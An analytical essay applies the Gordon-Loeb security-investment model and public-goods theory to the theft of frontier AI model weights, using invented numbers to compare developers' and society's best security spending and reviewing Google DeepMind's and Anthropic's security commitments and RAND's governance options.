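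A developer that expects compensation for stolen weights has less reason to protect them. This is harmless when the threat of damages already deters the thief, since the public is then safe without the extra security. It matters when the thief does not fear a court but someone else covers the developer's loss. An intelligence service pays no damages, so a developer that fears theft by one still has its own losses to prevent. Insurance against stolen weights would remove much of that incentive, unless the insurer inspected developers' security and charged careless ones more.

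## How much security should society want?

A developer that considers only its own losses should spend on security until the last dollar prevents a dollar of those losses. Society should want the same rule applied to everyone's losses. Calculating the gap between these two levels of spending requires a formula that links spending to the chance of theft, and economists who study computer security have a standard one.

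### The owner's calculation

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should pay to protect information such as a customer list. Let L be what the firm loses if somebody gets in, and v the chance of that happening if the firm adds nothing to the security it already has. If the firm spends a further z, the chance falls to S(z). The firm chooses z to make this total as small as possible:

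S(z)L + z

Friedman, Landes and Posner's firm faced the same trade-off when it guarded a trade secret. Gordon and Loeb added assumptions about the shape of S. More spending always lowers the risk, each dollar lowers it by less than the one before, and no sum removes it entirely. One family of curves that fits is

S(z) = v/(αz + 1)^β

where α and β measure how much protection money buys.

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer would lose $5 billion if somebody stole its weights, and the chance of theft in a given year is 20 percent. Let β be 1 and α be 10 per billion dollars, so the first $100 million of spending halves the risk. The next halving takes another $200 million, and the one after that takes $400 million more.

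The expected loss without extra security is 20 percent of $5 billion, or $1 billion. The developer therefore chooses security spending z to minimise 1/(10z + 1) + z, in billions of dollars. The total is lowest when (10z + 1)² = 10, so 10z + 1 is about 3.16 and z is about 0.216. The developer spends $216 million, and the risk falls to 20 percent divided by 3.16, or 6.3 percent.

Its total cost, spending plus the remaining expected loss, is then $532 million. The total would be $600 million if it spent only $100 million, and $825 million if it spent $700 million. At the level of spending that minimizes the total, one more million dollars lowers the risk by about 0.02 percentage points, which is worth $1 million to the developer.

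For any numbers, as long as β is 1, the best spending is

z* = (√(αvL) − 1)/α

or nothing at all if αvL is less than 1.

### Where the 37 percent rule comes from

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for the family above and one other, a firm should never spend more than about 37 percent (1/e, where e ≈ 2.718) of its expected loss on security. This is a share of the expected loss, though people sometimes misread it as a share of what the information is worth. In the example, the expected loss is $1 billion, so the ceiling is about $370 million, or about 7 percent of the $5 billion at stake.

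The ceiling follows from a little algebra. Let x be the expected loss that the first dollar of spending would save, which is αvL when β is 1. The best level of spending is then (√x − 1)/x of the total expected loss. This share is zero when x is 1, peaks at 25 percent when x is 4, and then falls. The developer in the example has an x of 10, so it spends 21.6 percent of its expected loss.

Larger values of β raise the peak, and in the limit every dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. The share is then (ln x)/x, with a maximum of 1/e. It peaks at an intermediate x because a firm that gains little from its first dollar spends little, and a firm that gains a lot gets most of its protection for a small share of the loss.

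Marc Lelarge proved in *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) that the ceiling holds for a much wider class of curves, those where each additional dollar removes no larger a fraction of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

The rule can fail when that condition is not met. Suppose the owner can eliminate a threat for $950 million, with each dollar removing the same amount of risk. If the expected loss is $1 billion, each dollar spent reduces it by slightly more than a dollar, so the owner should spend the full $950 million. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson used slightly curved versions of this straight-line relationship between spending and risk to show that the best spending can reach almost 50 percent of the expected loss under Gordon and Loeb's own assumptions. With one technical assumption relaxed, it can come close to 100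 percent.

Willemson also saw no reason to think that either of Gordon and Loeb's families matches any real situation. The 37 percent figure therefore rests on a guess about how spending affects risk. The guess is reasonable for an ordinary company adding staff and software to a system that already has some security, which is the case Gordon and Loeb had in mind.

### Adding the harm to outsiders

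Gordon and Loeb counted only the firm's own loss. In 2015, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, they added harm to other people, and Gordon, Loeb and Zhou later summarised that work in *Investing in Cybersecurity*. If E is the external harm of a theft, society should minimise S(z)(L + E) + z. The ceiling becomes 37 percent of v(L + E), so each extra dollar of expected external harm raises the most society could want to spend by 37 cents.

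The table applies this to the invented developer. The last column gives the cost to society if the developer spends the $216 million it prefers, regardless of the external harm.

| External harm (E) | Society's best spending | Risk that remains | Cost of leaving spending at $216m |
|---|---|---|---|
| −$5bn (a pure transfer) | $0 | 20% | $216m |
| −$4bn | $41m | 14.1% | $97m |
| $0 | $216m | 6.3% | $0 |
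| $4.5bn | $336m | 4.6% | $45m |
| $45bn | $900m | 2% | $1.5bn |

The first row shows the classic view of precautions, in which every dollar of security is waste. Friedman and colleagues' weaker claim, that other people's gains offset part of the loss, is closer to the second row, where society still wants far less security than the developer buys. If those gains offset more than $4.5 billion of the $5 billion loss, society wants no security, because the first dollar spent would save it less than a dollar.

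Some security spending may be justified even when theft is a pure transfer. Gordon and Loeb take the number of attempted thefts as given, so their model leaves out the effort saved when good security deters thieves. Shavell's work on burglary shows that this saving can be large. E should also include the value of products that developers never build because they expect to lose them.

The developer spends as much on security as society would want when a theft leaves outsiders no better or worse off on net. If outsiders lose on net, the developer spends too little, but the shortfall matters surprisingly little when their losses are moderate. Suppose thirty criminal groups each use the stolen model to do an extra $150 million of damage, as the group in the earlier example did over five months. The total would be $4.5 billion, nearly as much as the developer's own loss. Society would want another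 $120 million of security, but going without it would cost society only $45 million after subtracting the money saved. A regulator could easily waste more than that by getting the rules slightly wrong.

The bottom row, by contrast, assumes an external harm of $45 billion, which is the average harm from a theft with a 4.5 percent chance of leading to a $1 trillion disaster. Society would then want more than four times what the developer spends on security, and would lose about $1.5 billion a year without the increase.

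The total harm, L + E, is ten times higher in the bottom row than in the middle one, but spending is only about four times higher because each halving of the risk costs twice as much as the one before.

The spending in these examples has to include every cost of security, such as slower research. A developer that seems to spend very little on guards and software may already be spending more than the table suggests.

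### What compensation does to the numbers

Damages go only to the developer, so they lower L in its calculation without helping anyone else. If the developer recovers half of its loss on average, it acts as if L were $2.5 billion. It then cuts its security spending from $216 million to $124 million, and the risk rises from 6.3 to 8.9 percent.

The payment doesn't change the total harm of a theft, because the thief loses whatever the developer recovers. Society saves $93 million on security but accepts 2.6 percentage points of extra risk. The change is a good one if outsiders would gain $4 billion from the theft, because the extra risk then costs society $26 million a year. If outsiders would lose $45 billion, the extra risk costs $1.3 billion a year, far more than the savings.

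Defenders of the classic argument expect the law to deter thieves as well as compensate owners. To bring the risk back to 6.3 percent, its level before the courts stepped in, the threat of punishment would have to cut v from 20 percent to 10 percent. The developer would respond by cutting its spending again, to $58 million. The risk would still be 6.3 percent, because the developer's best choice of spending leaves a risk of √(v/(αL)), and v and L would both have halved. Society would get the same protection for $158 million less, apart from the cost of the courts.

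That is a real saving, and it may be achievable for theft by commercial rivals. But if most of the 20 percent risk comes from intelligence services, courts will not halve it or recover half the loss, and the developer will keep spending about $216 million. Insurance could then do more damage than the courts, because an insurer that covered half the loss would pay the developer no matter who stole the weights. The developer would cut its spending to $124 million, and nothing would deter the thieves.

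### When protection comes in steps

On the smooth curves above, a little more money always buys a little more safety. Protection against states probably doesn't work like that, because one gap can make the other defences useless.

Attackers' budgets also vary widely. In AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, which builds on RAND's five levels, the second-strongest class of operation has about 100 people and up to $10 million, and states run more than 100 such operations a year. The strongest class, which SL5 is meant to stop, can spend up to $1 billion. Defences that raised the cost of a theft to $50 million would make it unaffordable for the smaller operations but still cheap for the largest.

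Suppose that stopping a determined state costs $3 billion a year, that spending less achieves nothing, and that the full sum cuts the annual risk of theft from 20 percent to 2 percent. If a theft would cost the developer $5 billion, the security would save it 18 percent of that on average, or $0.9 billion a year, so it would not spend the $3 billion. If a theft would also do $45 billion of harm to others, society would gain 18 percent of $50 billion, or $9 billion a year. Society is therefore $6 billion worse off each year that the developer doesn't spend the money.

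If the external harm is $4.5 billion, the same step is worth only $1.7 billion to society, which should also decline it. The step becomes worthwhile once the external harm passes about $11.7 billion, equivalent to a 1.2 percent chance that a theft leads to a trillion-dollar disaster. The 37 percent ceiling no longer applies. With $45 billion of external harm, society should be willing to pay up to $9 billion, or 90 percent of the expected loss.

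The $3 billion figure is invented but not unreasonable. An essay from the think tank IFP, written by one of the people behind RAND's security levels, estimates that building full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. A $30 billion programme spread over ten years would cost $3 billion a year before interest and running costs. Some of that money would go on chips and power that any data centre needs, so the security part would cost less. But chips don't last ten years, and replacing them would raise the annual cost.

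The technology has also moved on since 2024, when RAND thought SL5 was out of reach. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 data centers for running trained models and says developers could build them today with proven technology. They would have limited outside connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The cost of moving to SL5 should include the sales a developer would lose by isolating its best model.

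Gordon and Loeb's other family of curves, S(z) = v^(αz + 1), describes information that is very expensive to protect once it is highly vulnerable. In their example, a firm with $400,000 at stake should spend on protection only if the chance of a breach is between about 10 and 70 percent. Below that range the information is already safe enough, and above it the spending would reduce the risk too little to be worthwhile.

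This could describe a developer facing the strongest states. Suppose such a state has a 90 percent chance of success and α is 1 per billion dollars. The first $1 billion of security would cut that chance only to 81 percent. This would save the developer an expected $450 million, less than the security costs, so it would spend nothing. A company that makes little effort against states may therefore be acting in its own financial interest. But with $50 billion at stake in total, society would want $14.8 billion of security, which would cut the chance to 19 percent.

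### Does external harm change the last dollar?

In the Mercatus Center working paper *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?* (2012), the economist Eli Dourado argues that people are too quick to see a market failure wherever an activity affects outsiders. He argues that a benefit to outsiders matters only if the last dollar spent adds to it.

His illustration is schooling. Suppose that everyone benefits when children learn to read, that children can read by the sixth grade, and that nobody leaves school before the ninth. The benefit to others is enormous, but a subsidy that keeps students in school past the ninth grade adds nothing to it. Economists call such a benefit inframarginal. Similarly, a developer might already buy, out of self-interest, all the security that protects anyone else.

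The smooth curve in the example rules this out by assumption. The developer stops at $216 million, where another million dollars is worth $1 million to it and, if external harm is $45 billion, $9 million to everyone else. Dourado would be right on a different curve. Suppose $200 million buys every measure that works and cuts the risk from 20 to 6 percent. The developer spends the $200 million because that saves it $700 million in expected losses. Society wants the same amount spent, whether the external harm is zero or $450 billion. Outsiders still face a 6 percent chance of a disaster, but no extra spending would reduce it.

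Dourado thought banks and other private owners of critical infrastructure were mostly in this position. They would lose huge sums in an attack, and surveys found that their executives took security seriously. He made an exception for regulated public utilities, whose spending depends on regulators' rules and may well be too low. He cited an estimate by Kevin Soo Hoo that firms spend too much on computer security, because it earned them less than other technology did. Dourado saw few examples of worthwhile precautions that firms were neglecting. If they did too little, he suspected, it was because nobody knew what else would work.

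In 2021 criminals shut down Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, with ransomware, which led to emergency declarations in 17 states. Healey, Kaplan and McNeill (2025), in *Understanding Cyber Market Failures*, blame the company's weak security for costs that fell on many people who weren't its customers. The case is good evidence that the harm to outsiders can be large, but answering Dourado would also require showing that a precaution the company skipped was worth its price.

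Part of that work has been done for model weights. RAND's 2024 study lists measures at SL4 that developers near SL3 have not fully adopted, such as hardware limits on how fast data can leave. Developers therefore still have known precautions to buy, and lack of knowledge is not the only obstacle. But RAND sorted the measures by the attackers they stop and did not estimate how much risk each million dollars removes, so Dourado could still fairly ask whether a particular measure is worth the money.

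The last dollar may also matter more for securing weights than for schooling. A developer's first purchases keep out amateurs and criminals, who might post the weights online and ruin its business. The remaining thieves are mostly states. An intelligence service that runs the model quietly takes few customers, so its theft might cost the developer $1 billion instead of $5 billion. The $3 billion step would then save the developer only $180 million, though the harm to outsiders from such a theft could be greater. The gap between private and public interest is therefore widest for the security that the developer hasn't bought yet.

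Dourado accepts in a note that his argument is weaker when spending comes in steps, because an external benefit will then sometimes cause a market failure. In the example, the market fails when the external harm is $45 billion but not when it is $4.5 billion.

He also argues, following the economist Ronald Coase, that the victims may be able to avoid the harm more cheaply than the person who causes it. If hospitals and banks could avoid $40 billion of the $45 billion in harm by spending $10 billion on emergency fixes once a theft became known, the external harm of the theft would be $15 billion. Society's best spending on the smooth curve would then fall from $900 million to $532 million. Outsiders can only do this if they hear about the theft, and a state that steals weights will try to keep it secret.

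### The numbers nobody has

Dourado puts the burden of proof on those who want to intervene, and Healey and colleagues want regulators to show evidence of a market failure before writing rules. Harry Coker, then the US national cyber director, complained that little research existed on the gap between the risks a business has reason to reduce and the risks society wants reduced. For frontier weights, every input to the calculation is uncertain.

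There is no track record from which to estimate the chance of theft. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025. Even if no thefts had happened, that would be weak evidence of safety. If five leading developers each had an 18 percent chance of a theft every year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of no thefts in three years. The annual chance could be higher still if some thefts went unnoticed.

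It is just as unclear how much protection a given amount of spending buys. If the optimists among RAND's experts are right that SL3 would stop everybody, protection rises steeply with spending and soon levels off, which would support Dourado's view. The pessimists' answers imply that protection jumps only after very high spending, or never. Researchers keep refining the formula, and *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) allows for attacks that arrive in bursts, but this doesn't help much when nobody has measured how risk responds to spending.

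The developer's own loss is probably the easiest input to estimate, since the company knows its customers and prices. But that loss still depends on who the thief is and, as Ord argues, on how much the thief must pay to run the model.

External harm (E) is the hardest term to estimate. It could be negative if the weights leaked publicly and did little damage, and its upper end depends on rare disasters. If a theft has one chance in 10,000 of causing a $1 trillion disaster, that adds $100 million to E and hardly changes the best level of spending from the developer's $216 million. If the chance is one in 100, it adds $10 billion, and the best spending on the smooth curve rises to about $448 million. The evidence on misuse so far doesn't show which probability is closer to the truth.

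Gordon and Loeb warned against using their model for national assets or for losses that could be catastrophic. They assume a firm cares only about the average outcome, so a 1 percent chance of losing $1 trillion is no worse than a certain loss of $10 billion. Most people would pay extra to avoid the gamble. In that respect, the spending in the bottom row of the table is too low.

A government has to choose a level of security without knowing E. If it cares only about averages, it should use the average of its guesses for E. Someone who thinks $4.5 billion and $45 billion are equally likely should want $671 million of security, which is closer to the $900 million that suits the higher guess than to the $336 million that suits the lower one. Spending too little is also the more expensive mistake in this example. Spending $336 million when the true harm is $45 billion costs society about $730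 million, while spending $900 million when the true harm is $4.5 billion wastes about $320 million.

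## Is one developer's security a public good if others leak?

A developer that secures its weights protects outsiders only if thieves can't get the same abilities elsewhere. Several companies now have models of similar strength, a thief could steal from any of them, and some companies publish their weights. One developer could therefore spend $900 million a year on security and still see an equally capable model appear online.

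### The lock and the benefit

The guards at a developer's data centre fail both tests of a public good. They can't protect a rival's building at the same time, and the developer can exclude others because it alone decides where the guards work. Encryption, access rules and staff vetting also protect profits that belong only to the developer. Taken by themselves, all of these measures are private goods.

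Securing model weights benefits the public when it keeps a dangerous model from criminals and hostile states. Protecting a hospital from attack in this way doesn't leave a bank less protected, and no developer could withdraw the protection from either. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, list the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war as goods of the same type.

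Some people would rather not have this good, but they can't opt out of it. For example, keeping a model's weights secret hurts a small software firm that would have used a leaked copy to check its own code.

Weight security is like vaccination in that its benefit to others depends on what everyone else does. People get vaccinated mainly to protect themselves, and their neighbours benefit because the disease spreads less. But one vaccinated person does little for a town where everyone else is infected.

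### How separate efforts combine

Economists traditionally assumed that the supply of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions, as with donations to a park. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described other possibilities. With a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution determines the supply. If each resident of an island builds the stretch of sea wall on their own land, the sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so a resident who builds higher than that wastes the extra stone. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, as when several batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit is enough.

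Economists have since applied the same rules to the reliability of computer systems. One careless programmer can let an attacker in, which is a weakest-link problem, while a good overall design may need only one talented designer.

To see which rule fits model weights, suppose three developers hold equally capable models and each has a 10 percent chance of a theft in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 percent. The table shows what happens as developers cut their own risk to 1 percent. In the last column the thefts are correlated, because a single attacker has a tool that works either against every developer with ordinary defences or against none of them.

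| Who improves | Chance of at least one leak, independent thefts | Chance of at least one leak, one tool for all |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 27.1% | 10% |
| One developer | 19.8% | 10% |
| Two developers | 11.8% | 10% |
| All three | 3.0% | 1% |
| All three, but a fourth publishes an equal model | 100% | 100% |

If thefts are independent, the first developer to improve its security cuts its own risk of a leak by nine percentage points and the public's risk by 7.3, because the public benefits only if neither of the other developers leaks (0.09 × 0.81). If a leak would do $45 billion of harm to outsiders, the improvement is worth about $3.3 billion a year to them, compared with about $4.1 billion if the developer had no rivals. So the weakest-link rule describes this case badly, since one careful developer still does most of the good it would do without rivals.

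The rule fits better when another developer is very careless. If one of the other two had an 80 percent chance of a leak, the same improvement would lower the public's risk by only 1.6 percentage points. The rule fits exactly in the last column, where improvements do nothing until every developer has made them.

Real developers probably fall between the two columns. They buy chips from the same few makers and run some of the same software, so one unknown flaw could expose several of them at once. But bribing an employee gets a thief into only one company.

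Once one developer publishes its model, the capability will spread whatever the other companies do. If the fourth developer publishes its equally capable model later, security delays the spread until then, which for hacking ability is currently about half a year. That delay has value, but the table's one-year risks overstate what the spending prevents.

The table also treats the spread as all or nothing. That fits a thief who posts the weights online, since a second leak of an equal model would add little, but not spies who keep what they steal. If a different government is after each of the three models, each theft arms another government and the harms add up. One developer's improvement then prevents the full nine points' worth of harm, however weak its rivals' security is.

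### Who has a reason to go first?

People on the island gain little by shirking, because a low wall lets their own land flood too. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted that people would free ride least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods, and their experiments strongly confirmed this.

Expectations are a bigger problem than shirking. If everyone expects one-metre sea walls, a resident who builds two metres wastes the extra effort. If everyone expects three metres, a resident who builds only one floods the island, including their own house. Either height can therefore last, even if everyone would prefer the higher one.

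Developers find it harder to settle on the better level of security when they don't know each other's costs. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, analyse weakest-link goods whose contributors know only their own costs, and find that even the best stable outcome is inefficient. One reason is that contributors do less when they suspect that someone else's costs are high, because they expect part of their own effort to be wasted. AI developers are in much the same position, since none of them knows how much strong security would slow a rival's research or how good the rival's defences already are.

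A developer also has some stake in its rivals' security, because if any one of three equal models appears online, all three companies lose business to cheap copies. This gives each company less reason to protect its own model, as Friedman, Landes and Posner argued about secrets that are likely to get out anyway. The hypothetical developer that stood to lose $5 billion would spend $216 million a year if it worried only about its own weights. If two equal rivals each had a 10 percent chance of leaking, and a rival's leak would cost it the same $5 billion, it would spend about $185 million. Weak security at one company therefore lowers spending at the others, even if nobody is trying to free ride.

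### Attackers who go next door

The calculations so far assume that one developer's security improvements leave the risk to others unchanged. But a thief who finds one target too hard may try another, as some car thieves in Mexico did when they knew which models had a hidden transmitter.

Suppose that after the first developer cuts its risk to 1 percent, attackers turn to the other two and raise their risk from 10 to 13 percent each. The chance of at least one leak is then 25.1 percent instead of 19.8, and most of the public benefit is lost. If the others' risk rose above about 14 percent, the public would be worse off than if no developer had improved its security, though the first developer would still consider its money well spent.

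Displacement on that scale seems unlikely for the attackers who matter most. A state that can run dozens of operations at once doesn't have to choose between targets, so it was probably attacking all three developers already. A thief who wants the best model can't get it from a company that is six months behind. Displacement is a bigger concern with criminal groups that have limited time and would settle for any strong model.

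The answer also depends on whether attackers can tell which developers are well defended. Anthropic (2026) publishes its security goals in a *Frontier Safety Roadmap* but removes some details, partly to avoid revealing its current protections to attackers. Hiding these details may also help other developers, because attackers who can't tell a hard target from an easy one have less reason to switch targets.

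### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic commit to

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both describe security as a collective problem but draw different conclusions. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls the safety and security of frontier models "a global public good". It sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and recommends a security level (SL) for each, based on RAND's scale. For models that could greatly help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack, it recommends SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-funded criminals. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI progress, and SL4 for one that could fully automate the work of any of the company's teams that improve AI.

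Google DeepMind says its security recommendations will work only if the entire frontier field applies them, and will be "of limited social utility if not". It says the field as a whole must also take on SL4. If similar public models have weaker security, it sees limited benefit in better protection and may lower its recommendation. It can also judge its own security adequate if its safeguards match those other developers apply to comparable models.

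Google DeepMind is right about a model that anyone can already download. But it goes too far if rivals' security is only imperfect, because in the example the first developer to improve still cuts the overall risk of a leak by 7.3 of a possible nine percentage points. The matching rule is more worrying. If all three developers used it, each could justify a 10 percent risk by citing the other two, and nobody would have to improve. The rule doesn't stop Google DeepMind from doing more, and the company notes that its actual security may often exceed the levels it recommends.

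Google DeepMind chose the SL2 variant for biological weapons because the people who would benefit most from a model that could help build them have low or medium resources, and it thinks they are unlikely to be able to steal the model. However, they wouldn't need to steal it if a more capable thief posted the weights online.

Anthropic had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, but it changed that commitment in February 2026, citing a collective action problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic itself promises to maintain or improve its existing protections and to fund ambitious security research. Security roughly in line with SL4 appears only in the industry recommendations, for models that could help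 skilled teams create new biological weapons or dramatically speed up AI research. The July 2026 revision keeps this division.

Anthropic's argument is more about the drawbacks of acting alone than the benefits. If one developer paused to put protections in place while others went ahead, it writes, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This is a better reason to hesitate over SL4 than Google DeepMind's, because strict security slows research and a rival that doesn't adopt it could overtake a developer that does. But Anthropic's example is a pause in development, so its argument doesn't justify skipping the many security measures that are far less burdensome than a pause.

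Anthropic also makes some promises that depend on competitors:

- If it has a significant lead with a model able to automate top research teams, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for its safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does.
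- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay.

"I will if you will" is a sensible promise for a weakest-link good, because each side wants stronger security once it trusts the others to adopt it too. But it is hard to know how secure the others are. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether a condition applies. Outsiders' assessments of Anthropic's own security are disputed, and Anthropic knows even less about a laboratory in Hangzhou. The second promise also requires all the relevant competitors to be careful, so a single competitor that published its weights would probably release Anthropic from it.

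Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. They see the main change as the starting point. Anthropic used to begin from strong protections and could relax them if others did less, while it now begins from weaker ones and will go further if others do or if it has a clear lead. They find the new version more honest but worry that other companies will use it as an excuse. The worry is reasonable, even though Anthropic has not weakened any existing protection, because an island resident who announces a lower wall changes what everyone else expects.

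Anthropic suggests that companies bound by a credible safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights, which could make security cheaper. They would then have to stop only the strongest attackers outside the regime. An agreement that included a major state could therefore replace some of the most expensive precautions, although that state could still break its promise not to steal weights.

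### Ideas and answers that get out

Even if every company secured its weights perfectly, their models' abilities could still spread, because rivals could copy algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a company that copied two years of a rival's insights could train an equally good model with about an eighth of the computing power.

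A developer can keep its weights, a file of terabytes, in one place, but an insight may be a few lines of code, something on a screen or a remark at a party. The RAND report identifies 44 ways in which insights leak and defines five security levels for them, modelled on those for weights. Experts consulted for the report rated human weaknesses, such as staff who talk too freely, as highly feasible routes for attackers of every ability, including amateurs.

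The main defence is to divide up knowledge so that few people know all of it. At the lower levels this mostly means good corporate practice. At the top two, developers would need isolated facilities and government-style vetting, and would have to restrict how researchers travel and communicate. RAND expects this to hurt productivity more than protecting weights does, because ideas are part of everyone's daily work.

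Stolen insights are useful only to someone with enough chips to train a model. Criminal gangs don't have enough, so weight security still keeps them from getting frontier models when insights leak. A state or large company may have enough, and for them weight security is only one of several barriers. Securing weights also protects some insights, since a thief can work out part of how the developer made a model by studying its weights.

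The reverse is true of distillation. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned in September 2026 that six China-based AI firms had run industrial-scale campaigns to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

Stopping distillation is closer to a weakest-link problem than guarding weights is. The four models come from four companies, and a firm blocked from one can query the other three. A company that limits its customers' use to prevent copying loses sales, while the copier loses perhaps a quarter of its supply of answers.

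Miles Brundage, who writes on AI policy, still thinks weights are the right thing to protect. He argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, written soon after the release of GPT-4.5, that people exaggerate what distillation can do. Even if DeepSeek partly distilled its R1 model from OpenAI's o1, R1 fell short of OpenAI's best models on various tests. Chinese models have improved greatly since then, but Kimi K3's failure to build any working Chrome exploit suggests that copying a model's answers still doesn't transfer everything. Brundage also suspects that protecting most algorithmic secrets would cost too much, since a person can remember one and pass it on in a sentence.

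Leaked insights and distillation reduce the value of weight security less than they first seem to. The time that open models need to catch up already reflects whatever their makers gained by both methods, and secure weights protect the lead that remains. If the agencies are right about the campaigns, Chinese developers were copying on a huge scale, and their models were still months behind in hacking ability.

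### Research that every developer can use

Knowledge of how to secure weights is much closer to a public good than security itself. Once someone publishes a network design that lets a model's answers out but keeps its weights in, every developer can use it without leaving less for the others, and the inventor can't take it back.

Brundage argues for paying for such work jointly. The whole sector could become safer at much lower cost, he says, if companies and governments each worked on part of the problem and published the results. One of his two priorities is confidential computing, a set of chip features that keep data private even from the machine's operator. When he wrote, these features did not work at the scale of large models, and nobody had tested them enough to trust them against serious attackers. The other is free, well-documented software that lets a company's staff query and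 adjust a model without being able to copy it. Companies' systems differ, but they run much of the same underlying software, so worked examples would save each of them effort.

Good tools are closer to a best-shot good than a weakest-link one, because developers need one excellent design more than five mediocre ones. Suppose a secure interface costs $200 million to develop and would save each of five developers $100 million. Together they would save $500 million, but none would build it alone, and each would prefer to free ride on another's work. Brundage therefore wants governments and philanthropists to help pay.

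Companies share some of this work voluntarily. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft SL5 standard, which anybody can read. Anthropic has built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security to find out how much productivity would fall, and it hopes other developers will learn from its published goals. Its October 2026 update on the project doesn't include a figure for that loss. Publishing one would help every developer that is deciding whether to isolate its own network, and would do almost no harm to Anthropic beyond what rivals and attackers might learn from it.

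A careful developer also has a selfish reason to help a careless one. Once it has cut its own risk to 1 percent, eliminating the rest would lower the chance of a leak somewhere by only 0.8 percentage points, while helping one of the other two go from 10 percent to 1 percent would lower it by 8 points. Brundage notes that countries with advanced nuclear security similarly help others guard their stockpiles, because hardly anybody benefits from loose weapons.

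Shared tools could have shared flaws, so one discovery might expose every developer at once. This matters less when a single leak causes most of the harm. Three developers with independent 1 percent risks have about a 3 percent chance of at least one leak, compared with 1 percent if they can only fail together. The greater danger is that attackers would put far more effort into breaking a tool that protects every frontier model than into breaking any one company's system, which is a good reason to spend heavily on testing the shared tool.

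Each developer that uses a published security design still has to buy the hardware, change how its researchers work and accept some delay, and it bears those burdens itself. Better research makes security cheaper, so more developers will adopt it, but it won't stop a company that intends to publish its weights.

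## Who should pay for security the developer would not buy?

In the earlier example, stopping a determined state costs $3 billion a year. It would save the developer $0.9 billion a year and society $9 billion, so the developer won't buy the protection unless somebody covers the $2.1 billion difference. A government can make going without the protection more expensive for the developer, pay part of the bill, or provide some of the protection itself.

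### Five ways to close the gap

| Instrument | The developer takes the $3 billion step if | Who bears the extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standard | Breaking the rule costs it more than $2.1 billion a year | The developer and its customers |
| Liability for outsiders' losses | It expects to pay at least 26 percent of them | The developer and its customers |
| Subsidy or tax credit | The government pays at least 70 percent of the bill | Taxpayers |
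| Government supply | The government provides at least $2.1 billion worth of the protection | Taxpayers |
| Condition on federal contracts | The contracts earn it more than $2.1 billion a year | The developer, or the government if it pays higher prices |

A mandatory standard works even if nobody detects a theft. But the regulator has to set the level of security, and nobody knows how large the external harm is. If it is $4.5 billion instead of $45 billion, a rule that forces the $3 billion step wastes about $1.3 billion a year.

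Liability leaves the decision about how much to spend on security to the developer, which knows its own costs best. But victims can seldom trace their losses to a stolen model, so the developer would expect to pay for only part of the harm. On the smooth curve from the earlier example, a developer that expects to pay for a tenth of $45 billion in harm spends $336 million, while the socially optimal amount is $900 million.

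A subsidy can get the developer to spend exactly the right amount on security. The correct rate is the outsiders' share of the total harm, which is 90 percent if a theft costs the developer $5 billion and everyone else $45 billion. The developer then spends $900 million, of which taxpayers pay $810 million. Taxpayers get only $684 million of extra security, because the subsidy also applies to the $216 million the developer would have spent anyway. Subsidizing only the extra spending would be cheaper, but the developer would have a reason to understate what it had planned to spend and to relabel ordinary computing costs as security.

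Government supply makes the most sense for things that companies can't buy, such as intelligence about attackers. But government help also gives the developer a reason to spend less on security. If that help halved the risk of theft at every level of private spending, the developer would cut its own spending from $216 million to $124 million. The risk would then fall from 6.3 to 4.5 percent, instead of the 3.2 percent it would reach if the developer had not cut its spending.

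### Four models from RAND

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares how such instruments work in American security regimes for nuclear plants, chemical plants, the electric grid, health records, payment cards and government contractors. The RAND researchers also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, though few worked at AI companies at the time. Public data on security performance was too scarce to show which regime works best, so the ratings below are the researchers' judgements.

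| Model | Who enforces it | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory federal standards | A regulator in the Commerce Department | High | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell to federal agencies | The office that approves cloud services for government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of developers | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
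| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low | Low |

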